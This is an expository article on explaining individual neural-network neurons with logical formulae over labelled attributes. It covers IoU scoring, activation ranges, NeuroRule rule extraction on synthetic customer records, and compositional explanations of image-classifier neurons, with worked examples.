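# Explaining single neurons by activation ranges and logical formulae over data attributes

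## How a neuron explanation is written and scored

A neuron explanation is a human-readable description of the inputs for which one unit of an artificial neural network gives certain output values. The network's many units are arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle of the network will compute. People who want to know what a trained network has learned, or why it makes a certain mistake, therefore often begin by looking at when a single unit's output is high and when it is not.

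Some explanations of a neuron are logical formulae. To find one, researchers pick a range of the neuron's output values, collect the inputs that produce values in that range, and search a list of labelled properties for a combination, such as "water AND NOT blue", that holds for those inputs and for few others. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced this search, and *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended it from the highest output values to any range.

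### The parts of an explanation

A *neuron* is one unit of the network, and in most layers it gives one number per input, its *activation*. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, applies the same small filter at every position of the image. Researchers count the filter with all its outputs (a channel) as one neuron, so this neuron gives a grid of activations for each image, its *activation map*. The grid is coarse, perhaps 7 by 7 for a photograph a few hundred pixels wide. *Network Dissection* (2017), which Mu and Andreas built on, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation. Each pixel then has its own activation and is treated the way a whole input is in other layers.

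An *activation range* is an interval of a neuron's activation values. Many vision studies use only the top 0.5% of these values, while others group the values into several ranges and explain each one.

An *attribute* is a property that an input or pixel has or lacks, such as "age below 40" or "water". Vision papers usually call it a concept. A *formula* combines attributes with AND, OR and NOT, and its length is the number of attributes in it. The attributes come from a *probing dataset*, a collection of inputs with attribute labels that researchers use to examine the neuron. This need not be the network's training data. Formulas can only use attributes that the dataset labels, so if no label marks the corners of rooms, no formula will mention them, even if a neuron responds very cleanly to them.

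To compare a neuron with a formula, one turns each of them into a set. The neuron's *mask* is the set of probing inputs (or pixels) whose activation lies in the chosen range. The formula's mask is the set for which the formula is true. Call them N and L. The usual score is *intersection over union*, or IoU, also known as Jaccard similarity:

IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|

This is the number of inputs in both masks, divided by the number in at least one of them. It runs from 0, when the masks have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. For images, both counts include all pixels of all photographs, so the result is one ratio for the whole dataset, not an average of separate ratios for each photograph.

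### Ten photographs

Suppose the probing dataset has ten photographs with three attributes, and the neuron gives one activation for each photograph.

| Photograph | Animal | Grass | Night | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | 4.1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 3.8 |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | 3.3 |
| 4 | no | yes | no | 1.9 |
| 5 | no | yes | no | 1.7 |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | 1.4 |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | 1.2 |
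| 8 | yes | no | no | 0.3 |
| 9 | no | no | yes | 0.2 |
| 10 | yes | no | yes | 0.0 |

For the range from 3.0 upward, the neuron's mask is photographs 1, 2 and 3. Animals appear in six photographs (1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 10), including all three in the mask. The overlap is three and the union is six, so "animal" has an IoU of 3/6, or 0.5. The formula "animal AND grass" is true of only four photographs (1, 2, 3 and 7). The overlap is still three, but the union is now four, so the IoU rises to 0.75.

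Lowering the range to activations between 1.0 and 2.0 changes the neuron's mask to photographs 4 to 7. The IoU of "animal AND grass" drops to 1/7, because photograph 7 is the only one in both masks. The best short formula is now "grass AND NOT animal", which is true of photographs 4, 5 and 6 and has an IoU of 3/4.

| Formula | IoU, 3.0 and above | IoU, 1.0 to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.50 | 0.11 |
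| grass | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| night | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| animal AND grass | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| grass AND NOT animal | 0 | 0.75 |

No other formula of one or two attributes scores higher in either range. So for the same photographs, the same neuron has two explanations that contradict each other about animals. Each is right for its own range, so an explanation is incomplete if it doesn't state the range.

The best formula also depends on which connectives are permitted. Photographs 8, 9 and 10 have activations near zero, and "NOT grass" matches them perfectly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) allows only OR, AND and AND NOT between attributes, so a formula cannot be true of an input that has none of the formula's attributes. Under that rule "NOT grass" is not allowed by itself, and the shortest perfect formula is the longer "(animal OR night) AND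 NOT grass".

One can check every short formula by hand when there are only three attributes. La Rosa and Gilpin's counting rule gives about nine billion formulae of up to three attributes when there are a thousand attributes and three connectives to choose from. Most studies therefore use beam search, which lengthens formulae one attribute at a time and keeps only the few best at each step.

Ten photographs are of course far too few for a real explanation. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the IoU on a probing dataset as an estimate of a ratio of probabilities: the chance that an input lies in both masks over the chance that it lies in at least one. If the inputs are independent draws, then with probability 1 − δ the estimate is off by at most

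√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of probing inputs in the union of the masks. For 95% confidence and the toy union of four photographs, this gives 0.68, so the score of 0.75 is close to worthless as a statement about photographs in general. With 10,000 inputs in the union the margin is 0.014. Picking the best of many formulae costs something extra, since each candidate is another opportunity for a lucky score. To cover a thousand candidates at once one divides δ by a thousand, and the margin at 10,000 inputs grows to 0.023. Pixels need more caution than this suggests, because neighbouring pixels of one photograph are nowhere near independent.

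### What counts as a high score

One needs to know how large the masks are to judge whether an IoU of 0.1 is poor or an IoU of 0.8 is excellent.

Let the neuron's mask cover a share p of the data and the formula's mask a share q. The overlap can be no larger than the smaller mask, and the union no smaller than the larger one. Therefore

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

with equality when the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger. The fact is familiar from database work. Barlaug (2023), in *ShallowBlocker*, lists the corresponding size limits for matching records: two sets whose sizes differ too much cannot reach a given similarity, so a program can skip the comparison altogether.

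The maximum IoU for a neuron can be very low. If the activation range holds the top 0.5% of pixels (p = 0.005) and the attribute covers 5% of all pixels (q = 0.05), the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every pixel in the range falls on the attribute. The limit is less severe in the toy example, where "animal" covers 0.6 of the photographs and the upper range covers 0.3, so the score of 0.5 for "animal" was already the highest possible. Adding "AND grass" narrowed the formula, which was necessary to raise the score further.

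The ceiling also makes the search favour attributes of about the same size as the range, so wider ranges lead to larger, more general attributes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) gives this as a reason for a tight threshold, because a looser one links neurons to colours, textures and large regions.

The other thing to know is the score that two unrelated masks would get. If the masks are independent, they overlap on a share pq of the data, and their union covers p + q − pq. The expected IoU is

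pq / (p + q − pq)

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove this for the ecological problem of testing whether two species occur on the same islands more often than expected from their separate frequencies. They recommend judging a score by its distance from the expected value, not by its size alone.

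| Neuron's mask (p) | Formula's mask (q) | Ceiling | Unrelated masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 |

In the top row, a score of 0.1 is the highest any formula of that size could get, and about twenty times the chance level. Two unrelated masks score 0.33 if each covers half the data, and 0.82 if each covers nine tenths. A good explanation can therefore score lower than one that is unrelated to the neuron.

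Even the chance level is a lenient standard for a formula found by search, because it describes one formula picked without looking at the neuron. The best of several thousand unrelated formulae will usually score higher. Allowing longer formulae can also raise the best available score and never lowers it, because the formulae of up to three attributes include all those of up to two. La Rosa and colleagues warn for this reason that length can artificially inflate IoU.

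### Three questions behind one score

Some people read a formula such as "animal AND grass" as a description of what the photos have in common when the activation is in the range. Others read it as a prediction that a photo of an animal on grass will put the activation in that range. Still others assume that the network uses the neuron to recognise animals on grass. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

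La Rosa and colleagues use *activation coverage* to mean the share of the neuron's mask that the formula covers, |N ∩ L| / |N|. It measures how often the formula holds when the activation is in the range, and it has to be compared with how often the formula holds overall. In the toy example, grass is present in all three photographs of the upper range, but it is also present in seven of the ten photographs overall.

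**Does the attribute reliably put the activation in the range?** Dividing the overlap by the size of the formula's mask, |N ∩ L| / |L|, gives what La Rosa and colleagues call *detection accuracy*. The two best formulae in the toy example both have an IoU of 0.75 but differ in detection accuracy. The formula "animal AND grass" covers every activation in the upper range, but photograph 7 has both attributes and falls outside that range. The formula "grass AND NOT animal" always puts the activation in the middle range, but it misses photograph 7, which is also in that range.

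IoU merges the two shares into one number. If a is the activation coverage and d the detection accuracy, then

IoU = 1 / (1/a + 1/d − 1)

and so the IoU never exceeds the smaller of the two. An IoU of 0.1 may mean that the attribute is present at every activation in the range but puts only a tenth of its own instances there (a = 1, d = 0.1). It may also mean the reverse, or a mediocre 0.18 on both sides. Someone who wants to use the explanation would treat these neurons very differently.

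IoU is still a good score to search with because it penalizes both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The six pictures in the example show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" is too broad but has perfect activation coverage, and "dog" is too narrow but has perfect detection accuracy. Their IoU scores are 0.5 and 0.67, and only "pet" scores 1. The paper calls activation coverage recall and detection accuracy precision, but notes that the names swap if the neuron is treated as a classifier for the attribute. Published work uses both conventions.

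High detection accuracy is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it comes from counting, without changing the input. If nearly all aeroplanes in a probing dataset are in the sky, the counts may not show whether a neuron responds to aeroplanes or only to aeroplanes against sky. To find out, one would have to test the neuron on images of aeroplanes on the ground, or paste an aeroplane into a ground scene.

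Comparing masks cannot show whether a neuron's activation affects the output. If every connection leading out of the toy neuron had a weight of zero, the neuron would have no influence on the network, but every number in the tables above would stay the same. Mu and Andreas caution against reading their formulae as causal proof. Under the definition in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or manipulating it also removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

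To test whether a neuron affects the output, researchers change its activation and observe the result. The simplest way is *ablation*, which replaces the activation with zero or its average. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) propose a more specific test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. If a neuron in a language model supposedly represents years, researchers can ask the model which year comes after 2023, but swap in the activation the neuron had for a different year. If the neuron does represent the year, the answer should change to match. Ablation can show that the neuron affects the output, but not whether the formula describes that effect correctly.

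## Customer records: rules for grouped activation values in a small network

In a small enough network, one can write formulae for a neuron's activation ranges and also trace their effect to the output. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) did this in *NeuroRule* for networks that sort customer records into two groups. They worked in database research, where people wanted classification rules that they could read, check and turn into queries. Neural networks had a poor reputation there because nobody could read such rules off the weights.

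### The records and the network

The records are artificial. Each has nine fields: salary, commission, age, education level, make of car, zip code, house value, years of ownership and size of loan. A random generator fills them in, with salaries from 20,000 to 150,000 and ages from 20 to 80. A fixed function then puts each record in Group A or Group B. The main example, Function 2, uses only age and salary:

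| Age | Salary needed for Group A |
|---|---|
| under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 60 and over | 25,000 to 75,000 |

Everyone else belongs to Group B. Because the function is known, one can check the extracted rules against it, which is rarely possible with real customers.

Lu and colleagues divide each numeric field into intervals, such as six intervals of 25,000 for salary and six of ten years for age. They write the intervals in a "thermometer" code, in which a salary below 25,000 becomes 000001, a salary from 25,000 up to 50,000 becomes 000011, and so on up to 111111. Each digit represents one attribute, such as "salary at least 50,000". Commission has seven digits, which are all zero for a customer without commission. The nine fields together give 86 binary inputs.

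The network has one hidden layer, which starts with four neurons. Each applies the tanh function to its weighted sum, so its activation lies between −1 and 1. There are two output neurons, one per group, and the larger output decides the class. Lu and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 records and added a penalty for every weight w:

ε₁ · βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε₂ · w²

The first term levels off for large weights, so it mostly pushes small weights towards zero. The second term keeps large weights from growing too much.

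After training, Lu and colleagues prune the network by deleting links it can do without. Suppose a link from an input to a hidden neuron has weight w, and the link from that neuron to an output has weight v. The input is 0 or 1, so deleting the first link changes the neuron's weighted sum by at most |w|. The slope of the tanh function is at most 1 and that of the output function at most 1/4, so the output changes by at most |vw|/4. They delete the link if |vw| is at most 4η₂ for both outputs, which limits the change to η₂. A record whose output error was at most η₁ then keeps its class as long as η₁ + η₂ is below 0.5. This guarantee covers only one deletion at a time, and errors from several deletions can add up, so they retrain the network after every round. If no link meets the condition on |vw|, they delete the one with the smallest product. They stop pruning when accuracy would drop below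 a chosen level, here 90%.

Three hidden neurons, seven inputs and 17 links remained. Four of the inputs are salary thresholds (25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 125,000), two are age thresholds (40 and 60), and the last is "commission above zero". Function 2 also uses a salary threshold of 75,000, but that input was removed. The network doesn't need it because the generator gives a commission to exactly those customers who earn less than 75,000.

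### From activations to rules

Lu and colleagues next group each neuron's activations, going through the training records in order. The first activation starts a cluster. Each later activation joins the nearest cluster if it is within a distance ε, and otherwise starts a new cluster. Each cluster's final value is the average of its members. A cluster is roughly an activation range. The number of clusters is not fixed beforehand, unlike in the K-means grouping that some studies of image networks use.

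The grouping depends on the order of the records. With ε = 0.6, the activations 0.9, −0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 form three clusters in that order. If 0.5 comes first, 0.9 and 0.1 both join its cluster, and there are two clusters in total.

A check on accuracy guards against a bad grouping. Lu and colleagues replace every activation by the value of its cluster and run the rest of the network again. If accuracy falls below the required level, they reduce ε and regroup. This is a narrower test than ablation: it shows only whether the differences *within* a cluster matter to the classification. For Function 2, ε = 0.6 passed the check and gave these clusters:

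| Hidden neuron | Cluster values |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | −1, 0.24, 1 |

There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations of clusters, few enough to compute the output for each one. Five combinations give Group A, with an output for that group of at least 0.89. In the other thirteen it is at most 0.18, so there are no close calls. Three rules cover the five combinations. A record belongs to Group A if

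- neuron 2 is at 0 and neuron 3 at −1, or
- neuron 1 is at −1, neuron 2 at 1 and neuron 3 at −1, or
- neuron 1 is at −1, neuron 2 at 0 and neuron 3 at 0.24.

Only five of the eight clusters appear in these rules, so only those five need a formula over the inputs:

| Neuron and cluster | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1 at −1 | commission OR (no commission AND salary under 125,000 AND age 40 to 59) |
| 2 at 0 | salary under 100,000 AND age under 40 |
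| 2 at 1 | salary at least 100,000 OR age at least 40 |
| 3 at −1 | no commission OR (salary at least 25,000 AND age at least 60) |
| 3 at 0.24 | (commission AND salary at least 50,000 AND age under 40) OR (commission AND salary under 25,000 AND age at least 60) |

Neuron 2 is the easiest to follow because only two inputs still lead to it, "salary at least 100,000" and "age at least 40", so there are four input patterns to try. It is at 0 when both inputs are 0, and at 1 for the other three patterns. The search for these formulae looks for rules that cover every record in the cluster and none outside it, which amounts to requiring an IoU of 1 rather than maximising IoU.

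The last step is substitution. Take the second rule for Group A, where the neurons are at −1, 1 and −1. Neurons 1 and 3 can each reach −1 in two ways, which makes four pairings. Two of them contradict themselves, since nobody both has and lacks a commission, or is both under and over 60. The other two describe real customers: people of 60 and over with a commission and a salary of at least 25,000, and people aged 40 to 59 with no commission and a salary under 125,000. Treating the other two rules the same way gives the final list:

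| Rule | Group A if | Salary range this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | age under 40, salary under 100,000, no commission | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| 2 | age 60 or over, salary at least 25,000, commission | 25,000 to 75,000 |
| 3 | age 40 to 59, salary under 125,000, no commission | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 4 | age under 40, salary 50,000 to 100,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 |

Everyone else goes to Group B. Apart from customers exactly on a boundary, this is Function 2.

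The pruned network classified 96.3% of the training records and all 1,000 test records correctly. The training figure is probably lower because the generator was set to perturb the data by 5%. C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees directly from data, did better on the training records (98.7%) and worse on the test records (96.0%). Its rule version produced 18 rules, including one that uses the value of the customer's house and one that uses the loan, both of which are irrelevant to Function 2.

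The formulae for the single neurons look much less like Function 2 than the final rules do. When neuron 3 is at 0.24, the customer is either under 40 with a middling salary, and in Group A, or over 60 with a very low salary, and in Group B. Neuron 2 is needed to tell them apart. For Group A customers aged 40 to 59 and those over 60, the activations of all three neurons fall in the same clusters, although Function 2 lists the two age ranges separately. Even in this small, well-understood network, no neuron corresponds specifically to middle-aged customers in Group A.

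### Why the rules are exact here

The rules can reproduce the pruned network's decisions because a short, complete table lists every case at each step from record to class. The seven inputs determine the clusters, and the clusters determine the class. If the grouping preserves the decisions and the rules cover each table without error, substitution adds no errors.

This works only if the tables stay small. A neuron with n binary inputs has up to 2ⁿ input patterns, which is 32 for neuron 3 with its five inputs but about 8 × 10²⁵ for a neuron linked to all 86. The number of cluster combinations also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a hundred neurons with three clusters each would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷. When a neuron keeps too many inputs after pruning, Lu and colleagues train another small network to predict that neuron's cluster, prune the new network, and extract rules from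 it. They needed this for a genetics problem with 60 attributes.

The attributes also have to be exact. Here they are the network's own inputs, so the activations depend only on things the formulae can express. With photographs, by contrast, the network receives pixels, while the formulae use labels such as "water" that somebody added later. The customer data are also convenient because every threshold in Function 2 falls on an interval boundary. If the function had divided customers at age 45, a code in ten-year steps could not have expressed it.

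The results are less clear-cut for Function 4, which also uses education level. The pruned network classified 92.9% of test records correctly, and only two of the five rules extracted for Group A were always correct. Among 10,000 new records, one rule put 503 customers in Group A and was correct for 78.3% of them. It applies to everyone under 60 with one of the two lowest education levels and a salary of 50,000 to 75,000. Function 4 excludes those aged 40 to 59 with the lowest level, but the rule includes them. Lu and colleagues attribute such errors to the pruned network. The extraction step preserves the network's accuracy, so a rule can match the network and still misclassify customers.

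Agreement on the training records also does not guarantee agreement on every possible input. For example, Function 2 puts a 50-year-old who earns 60,000 and has no commission in Group B, but rule 3 puts this person in Group A because it uses commission as a proxy for salary. The generator never produces such a customer, so no ordinary test record would reveal the difference. With seven binary inputs, one could try every pattern. For networks in general, Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a set of extracted rules holds for all inputs is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to verify, but no known efficient method can establish in every case that none exists.

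### Deeper networks

NeuroRule belongs to a line of work that began in 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers with 81 distinct methods in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. They call a method *decompositional* if it extracts rules for individual neurons and then combines them, as Lu and colleagues did. A *pedagogical* method ignores the neurons and fits rules to the network's inputs and outputs. (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen's 2026 pedagogical method is also called *NeuroRule* but is unrelated to the 1995 one.) The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree, whether or not the network is right.

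Most of the 81 methods were designed for shallow networks. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended the decompositional approach to networks with several hidden layers. The algorithm starts at the output and fits a decision tree that predicts the class from thresholds on the last hidden layer's activations, such as "neuron 2 above 0.5". For each threshold, it fits a new tree that predicts whether the condition holds from the activations one layer down. It repeats this until the trees refer only to the inputs. It then combines the trees by substitution into one set of rules, as in NeuroRule, but with thresholds instead of clusters.

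Using a network's internal activations can produce more accurate rules than using its answers alone. Zilke and colleagues built a network by hand that computes whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are 1. A decision tree fitted only to the network's answers never did better than guessing on new inputs. DeepRED recovered the function perfectly from 150 of the 256 possible inputs, because the early neurons process small groups of inputs and the examples only had to cover the combinations within each group. However, the resulting rules contained 1,024 conditions, and no shorter list of this kind exists for the function.

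DeepRED needed a lot of memory and time even though the largest hidden layer in the five networks had only 40 neurons. About 46% of the runs ended early because they exceeded 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. On a network that separates handwritten ones from other digits, 4 of 21 runs finished, and none would have finished if unimportant pixels had not been removed first. On one of the two artificial datasets, the plain decision tree was both simpler and more faithful than DeepRED.

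El Mekkaoui and colleagues also object that decompositional methods assume each hidden neuron is meaningful by itself. Faster computers would not solve this problem, because networks often spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. The right intermediate terms may therefore be patterns across groups of neurons.

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, avoid some of this work by skipping layer-by-layer extraction, which they write typically works only for very small networks. They choose a single layer, find the neurons whose activations best separate each class from the others, and write rules over thresholds on those neurons. For a 66-million-parameter language model that sorts tweets by emotion, rules over the last layer classified 80.58% of test tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. Connecting those neurons to words was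 much harder. For the class "sadness", the keywords they derived scored 0.499 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. This was better than an existing emotion dictionary (0.297) but far below the match that Lu and colleagues found between neurons and inputs.

A whole language model can now be converted into rules, but it loses accuracy. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced two models block by block with logical rules and small tables, starting at the output and retraining the remaining layers after each replacement. On the same emotion task, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 70.0% for BERT and from 74.7% to 66.5% for DistilGPT2. A simple classifier based only on which word pieces occur in the tweet reached 64.0%, so DistilGPT2 lost much of its advantage over that classifier.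 Li and colleagues fitted the rules only to training tweets that the original model had classified correctly, which helps accuracy but makes the rules a poor guide to why the original model makes mistakes.

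## Scene photographs and sentence pairs: a logical formula for each neuron

Formulae for photographs have to use labels that people added to the pixels, whereas those for the customer records use the network's own inputs. Even the best formula built from such labels usually matches a neuron only loosely.

### One label per neuron

In *Network Dissection*, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues looked for the one label that best fits each neuron. Their probing dataset, Broden, merges five collections of labelled images and covers 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for a black pixel on a cat's leg. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so every pixel in a photograph of a bullring, including the sky, counts as "bullring".

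The procedure for one neuron has four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
4. Compute the IoU of the mask with every label, and keep the label with the highest score.

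Bau and colleagues call the neuron a detector if this score is above 0.04. A low threshold makes sense because a mask this small cannot score high with a label that covers much more of the data. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors, but the ranking of the networks they compared stayed about the same.

Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images per neuron, with the regions of highest activation highlighted, and judged whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, here trained to recognise places. Among the neurons that people could describe consistently, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of people's descriptions but only 37% of the automatic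 labels, because Broden's colours and textures could not describe many of the patterns there.

Another experiment, by Bau and colleagues, tested whether single neurons are worth explaining. They replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures held exactly the same information, because they were made by a rotation that later layers could undo. Yet the number of different labels with at least one detector fell by 80%. Labels therefore fit the actual neurons far better than they fit random mixtures, although a deliberately chosen mixture might fit better still.

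However, keeping only a neuron's top label often leaves out part of what the neuron responds to. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one neuron was active on both horses and dogs, and another was active on both white ellipsoids and jets.

### Building a formula

Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% threshold and the IoU score but searched over logical formulae. Each attribute is a formula, and formulae can be negated with NOT or joined with AND or OR to make new formulae. Because there are infinitely many formulae, they set a maximum length and used beam search.

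They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on the Places365 dataset to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as kitchen or coast. They probed the neurons with the scene collection ADE20K, for which Broden has 1,105 attributes: scenes, objects, parts and colours.

The search first scores each attribute on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of the ten by one attribute in every permitted way, scores the results and keeps the best ten again. This repeats until the formulae reach the maximum length. If an attribute can be added with OR, AND or AND NOT, each round scores about 10 formulae × 1,105 attributes × 3 operators ≈ 33,000 candidates. Reaching length ten means scoring about 300,000 candidates, which is manageable.

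Mu and Andreas illustrate the search with neuron 483:

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| water | 0.14 |
| river | 0.08 |
| blue | 0.006 |
| NOT blue | 0.004 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the last formula has a score of 0.13.) "NOT blue" is nearly useless alone, because it is true of almost all pixels and the neuron's mask covers only 0.5% of them, but it improves the final formula. The search can find this improvement because a new attribute doesn't need a good score of its own, as long as the formula it joins is among the best ten.

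Adding one attribute at a time also cannot produce some formulae, such as "(bed AND pillow) OR (sofa AND cushion)", which joins two pairs. The search may also miss a good pair if both attributes score poorly alone. La Rosa and Gilpin later addressed this problem with a search that guarantees the best formula. The formulae also depend on the choice of labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), for example, explains a Places365 network with the 459 labels of another collection, Pascal-Context.

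It helps to know exactly when an extra attribute raises the score. Suppose the current formula has IoU s = I/U, where I is the size of the overlap and U the size of the union. Joining an attribute by OR adds some pixels to the formula's mask. If x of them lie in the neuron's mask and y do not, the score becomes

(I + x) / (U + y)

Adding pixels raises the score exactly when x/y is greater than s, which means that the share of the added pixels in the neuron's mask is above s/(1 + s). For AND NOT, removing pixels raises the score when the share of them in the neuron's mask is below s/(1 + s).

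For example, the best single label for neuron 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. At that score, adding an attribute with OR raises the IoU if just 5% of the pixels it adds are in the neuron's mask. The best formula found with three attributes reached 0.12, and the best with ten reached 0.17. The ten-attribute formula includes bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

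The general part of this conclusion is convincing. Nobody who saw only the label "bullring" would expect high activations on a tennis court, and the longer formula corrects that mistake. The exception for football fields is less convincing. When the IoU is near 0.17, excluding football fields raises the score as long as less than about 14.5% of the removed pixels are in the neuron's mask. Only 0.5% of all pixels are in the mask, so the best formula would still contain "NOT football field" even if the neuron were almost thirty times as likely to have a top activation on the removed pixels as on an average one.

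A score of 0.17 also leaves much of the neuron's activity unexplained. If activation coverage and detection accuracy are equal, each is about 0.29, so the formula is false for about seven in ten pixels in the range. The low score is partly due to the labels. If a neuron were active on exactly the playing surface, every photograph with a scene label such as "bullring" would lower its score, because the label also covers the stands and the sky.

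### Longer formulae and higher scores

The mean IoU of the 512 neurons rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulae of up to ten attributes, an increase of 68%. Mu and Andreas saw little gain beyond length ten and used that length for the rest of their scene analysis.

Some increase was bound to happen, because allowing longer formulae never lowers the best available score. Beam search doesn't try every formula, but it can always pad an earlier one with a repeated attribute, since "A OR A" has the same mask as "A". For example, the published ten-attribute formula for neuron 12 includes "fire escape" twice with only ORs in between, so the second mention changes nothing.

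Mu and Andreas report that the increase is statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), but this is weak evidence for better explanations because the score could only go up. It would be more informative to compare the increase with what the same search achieves for masks unrelated to the labels, or to score each chosen formula on new photographs. New photographs would be a serious test because a scene label in Broden has only 38 images on average, so a few unusual pictures could be enough to bring an attribute into a formula.

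The increase also varies a lot between neurons. Mu and Andreas list neurons 0 to 39 without picking favourites, and these five come from that list:

| Neuron | Best single label | IoU, length 1 | Length 3 | Length 10 | What the pictures have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reception | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 | bars and other surfaces |
| 3 | auditorium | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 | screens |
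| 7 | vineyard | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 | fields of plants |
| 16 | ice skating rink | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 | nothing (gyms, windmills and others) |
| 34 | bed | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.034 | nothing (beds and shelves) |

For neurons 0 and 7, formulas with three attributes reach almost the same IoU as formulas with ten. Neuron 16 has the largest relative increase of the five neurons, but its formula achieves this by combining unrelated things: sports halls, windmills, hangars, fire escapes and a subway station corridor. A higher IoU can mean that the search has found the common theme behind a neuron's activations, or that the formula is long enough to include several themes.

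Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, propose a different score, detection accuracy, for comparing formulae of different lengths. It is the share of the formula's mask that lies in the neuron's mask, and they also use it to decide when to stop adding attributes. Detection accuracy can fall while IoU rises. If a neuron's mask has 1,000 pixels and an attribute covers 100 pixels, 50 of them in the mask, the IoU is 50/1,050, or 0.048, and the detection accuracy is 50%. Using OR to add a non-overlapping attribute that covers 1,000 pixels, 100 of them in the mask, raises the IoU to 150/1,950, or 0.077, but lowers the detection accuracy to 150/1,100, or 14%. Used alone, however, detection accuracy favours formulae that are too narrow.

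Mu and Andreas also find that fewer neurons share an explanation when the formulae are longer. With single labels, many neurons have the same explanation. "Pool table" is the best label for 15 neurons and "house" for 12. At length three, 97% of the assigned formulae belong to only one neuron, and at length ten all of them do. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the neurons are much more specialised than single labels suggest. It is not strong evidence, because with billions of possible formulae, even small random differences between two neurons' masks will usually give them different best formulae.

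### Which formulae make sense

A formula such as "A OR B OR C" may describe one thing that the labels have no word for, or three things that have nothing to do with each other. To find out which is more common, Mu and Andreas looked at 128 randomly chosen neurons, their ten-attribute formulae and the matching pictures. They judged 88 neurons (69%) to have a meaningful formula and 40 (31%) to be polysemantic, with at least some unrelated attributes. The examples below use formulae of length three:

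| Type | Neurons | Example | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related words, similar appearance | 50 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower | 0.06 |
| Unrelated words, similar appearance | 28 | cradle OR bus OR fire escape | 0.12 |
| A narrower version of a label | 10 | attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed | 0.15 |
| Polysemantic | 40 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom | 0.05 |

Mu and Andreas count the neuron for cradles, buses and fire escapes as meaningful because the pictures all show vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Somebody had to look at the pictures to see this, since the objects in the formula seem as unrelated as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. Another person might see a common pattern in some of the 40 polysemantic neurons, or none in some of the 28 meaningful ones. The IoU cannot replace this judgement, because the neuron for towers, which are plainly related,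 scores about the same as the one for operating rooms, castles and bathrooms.

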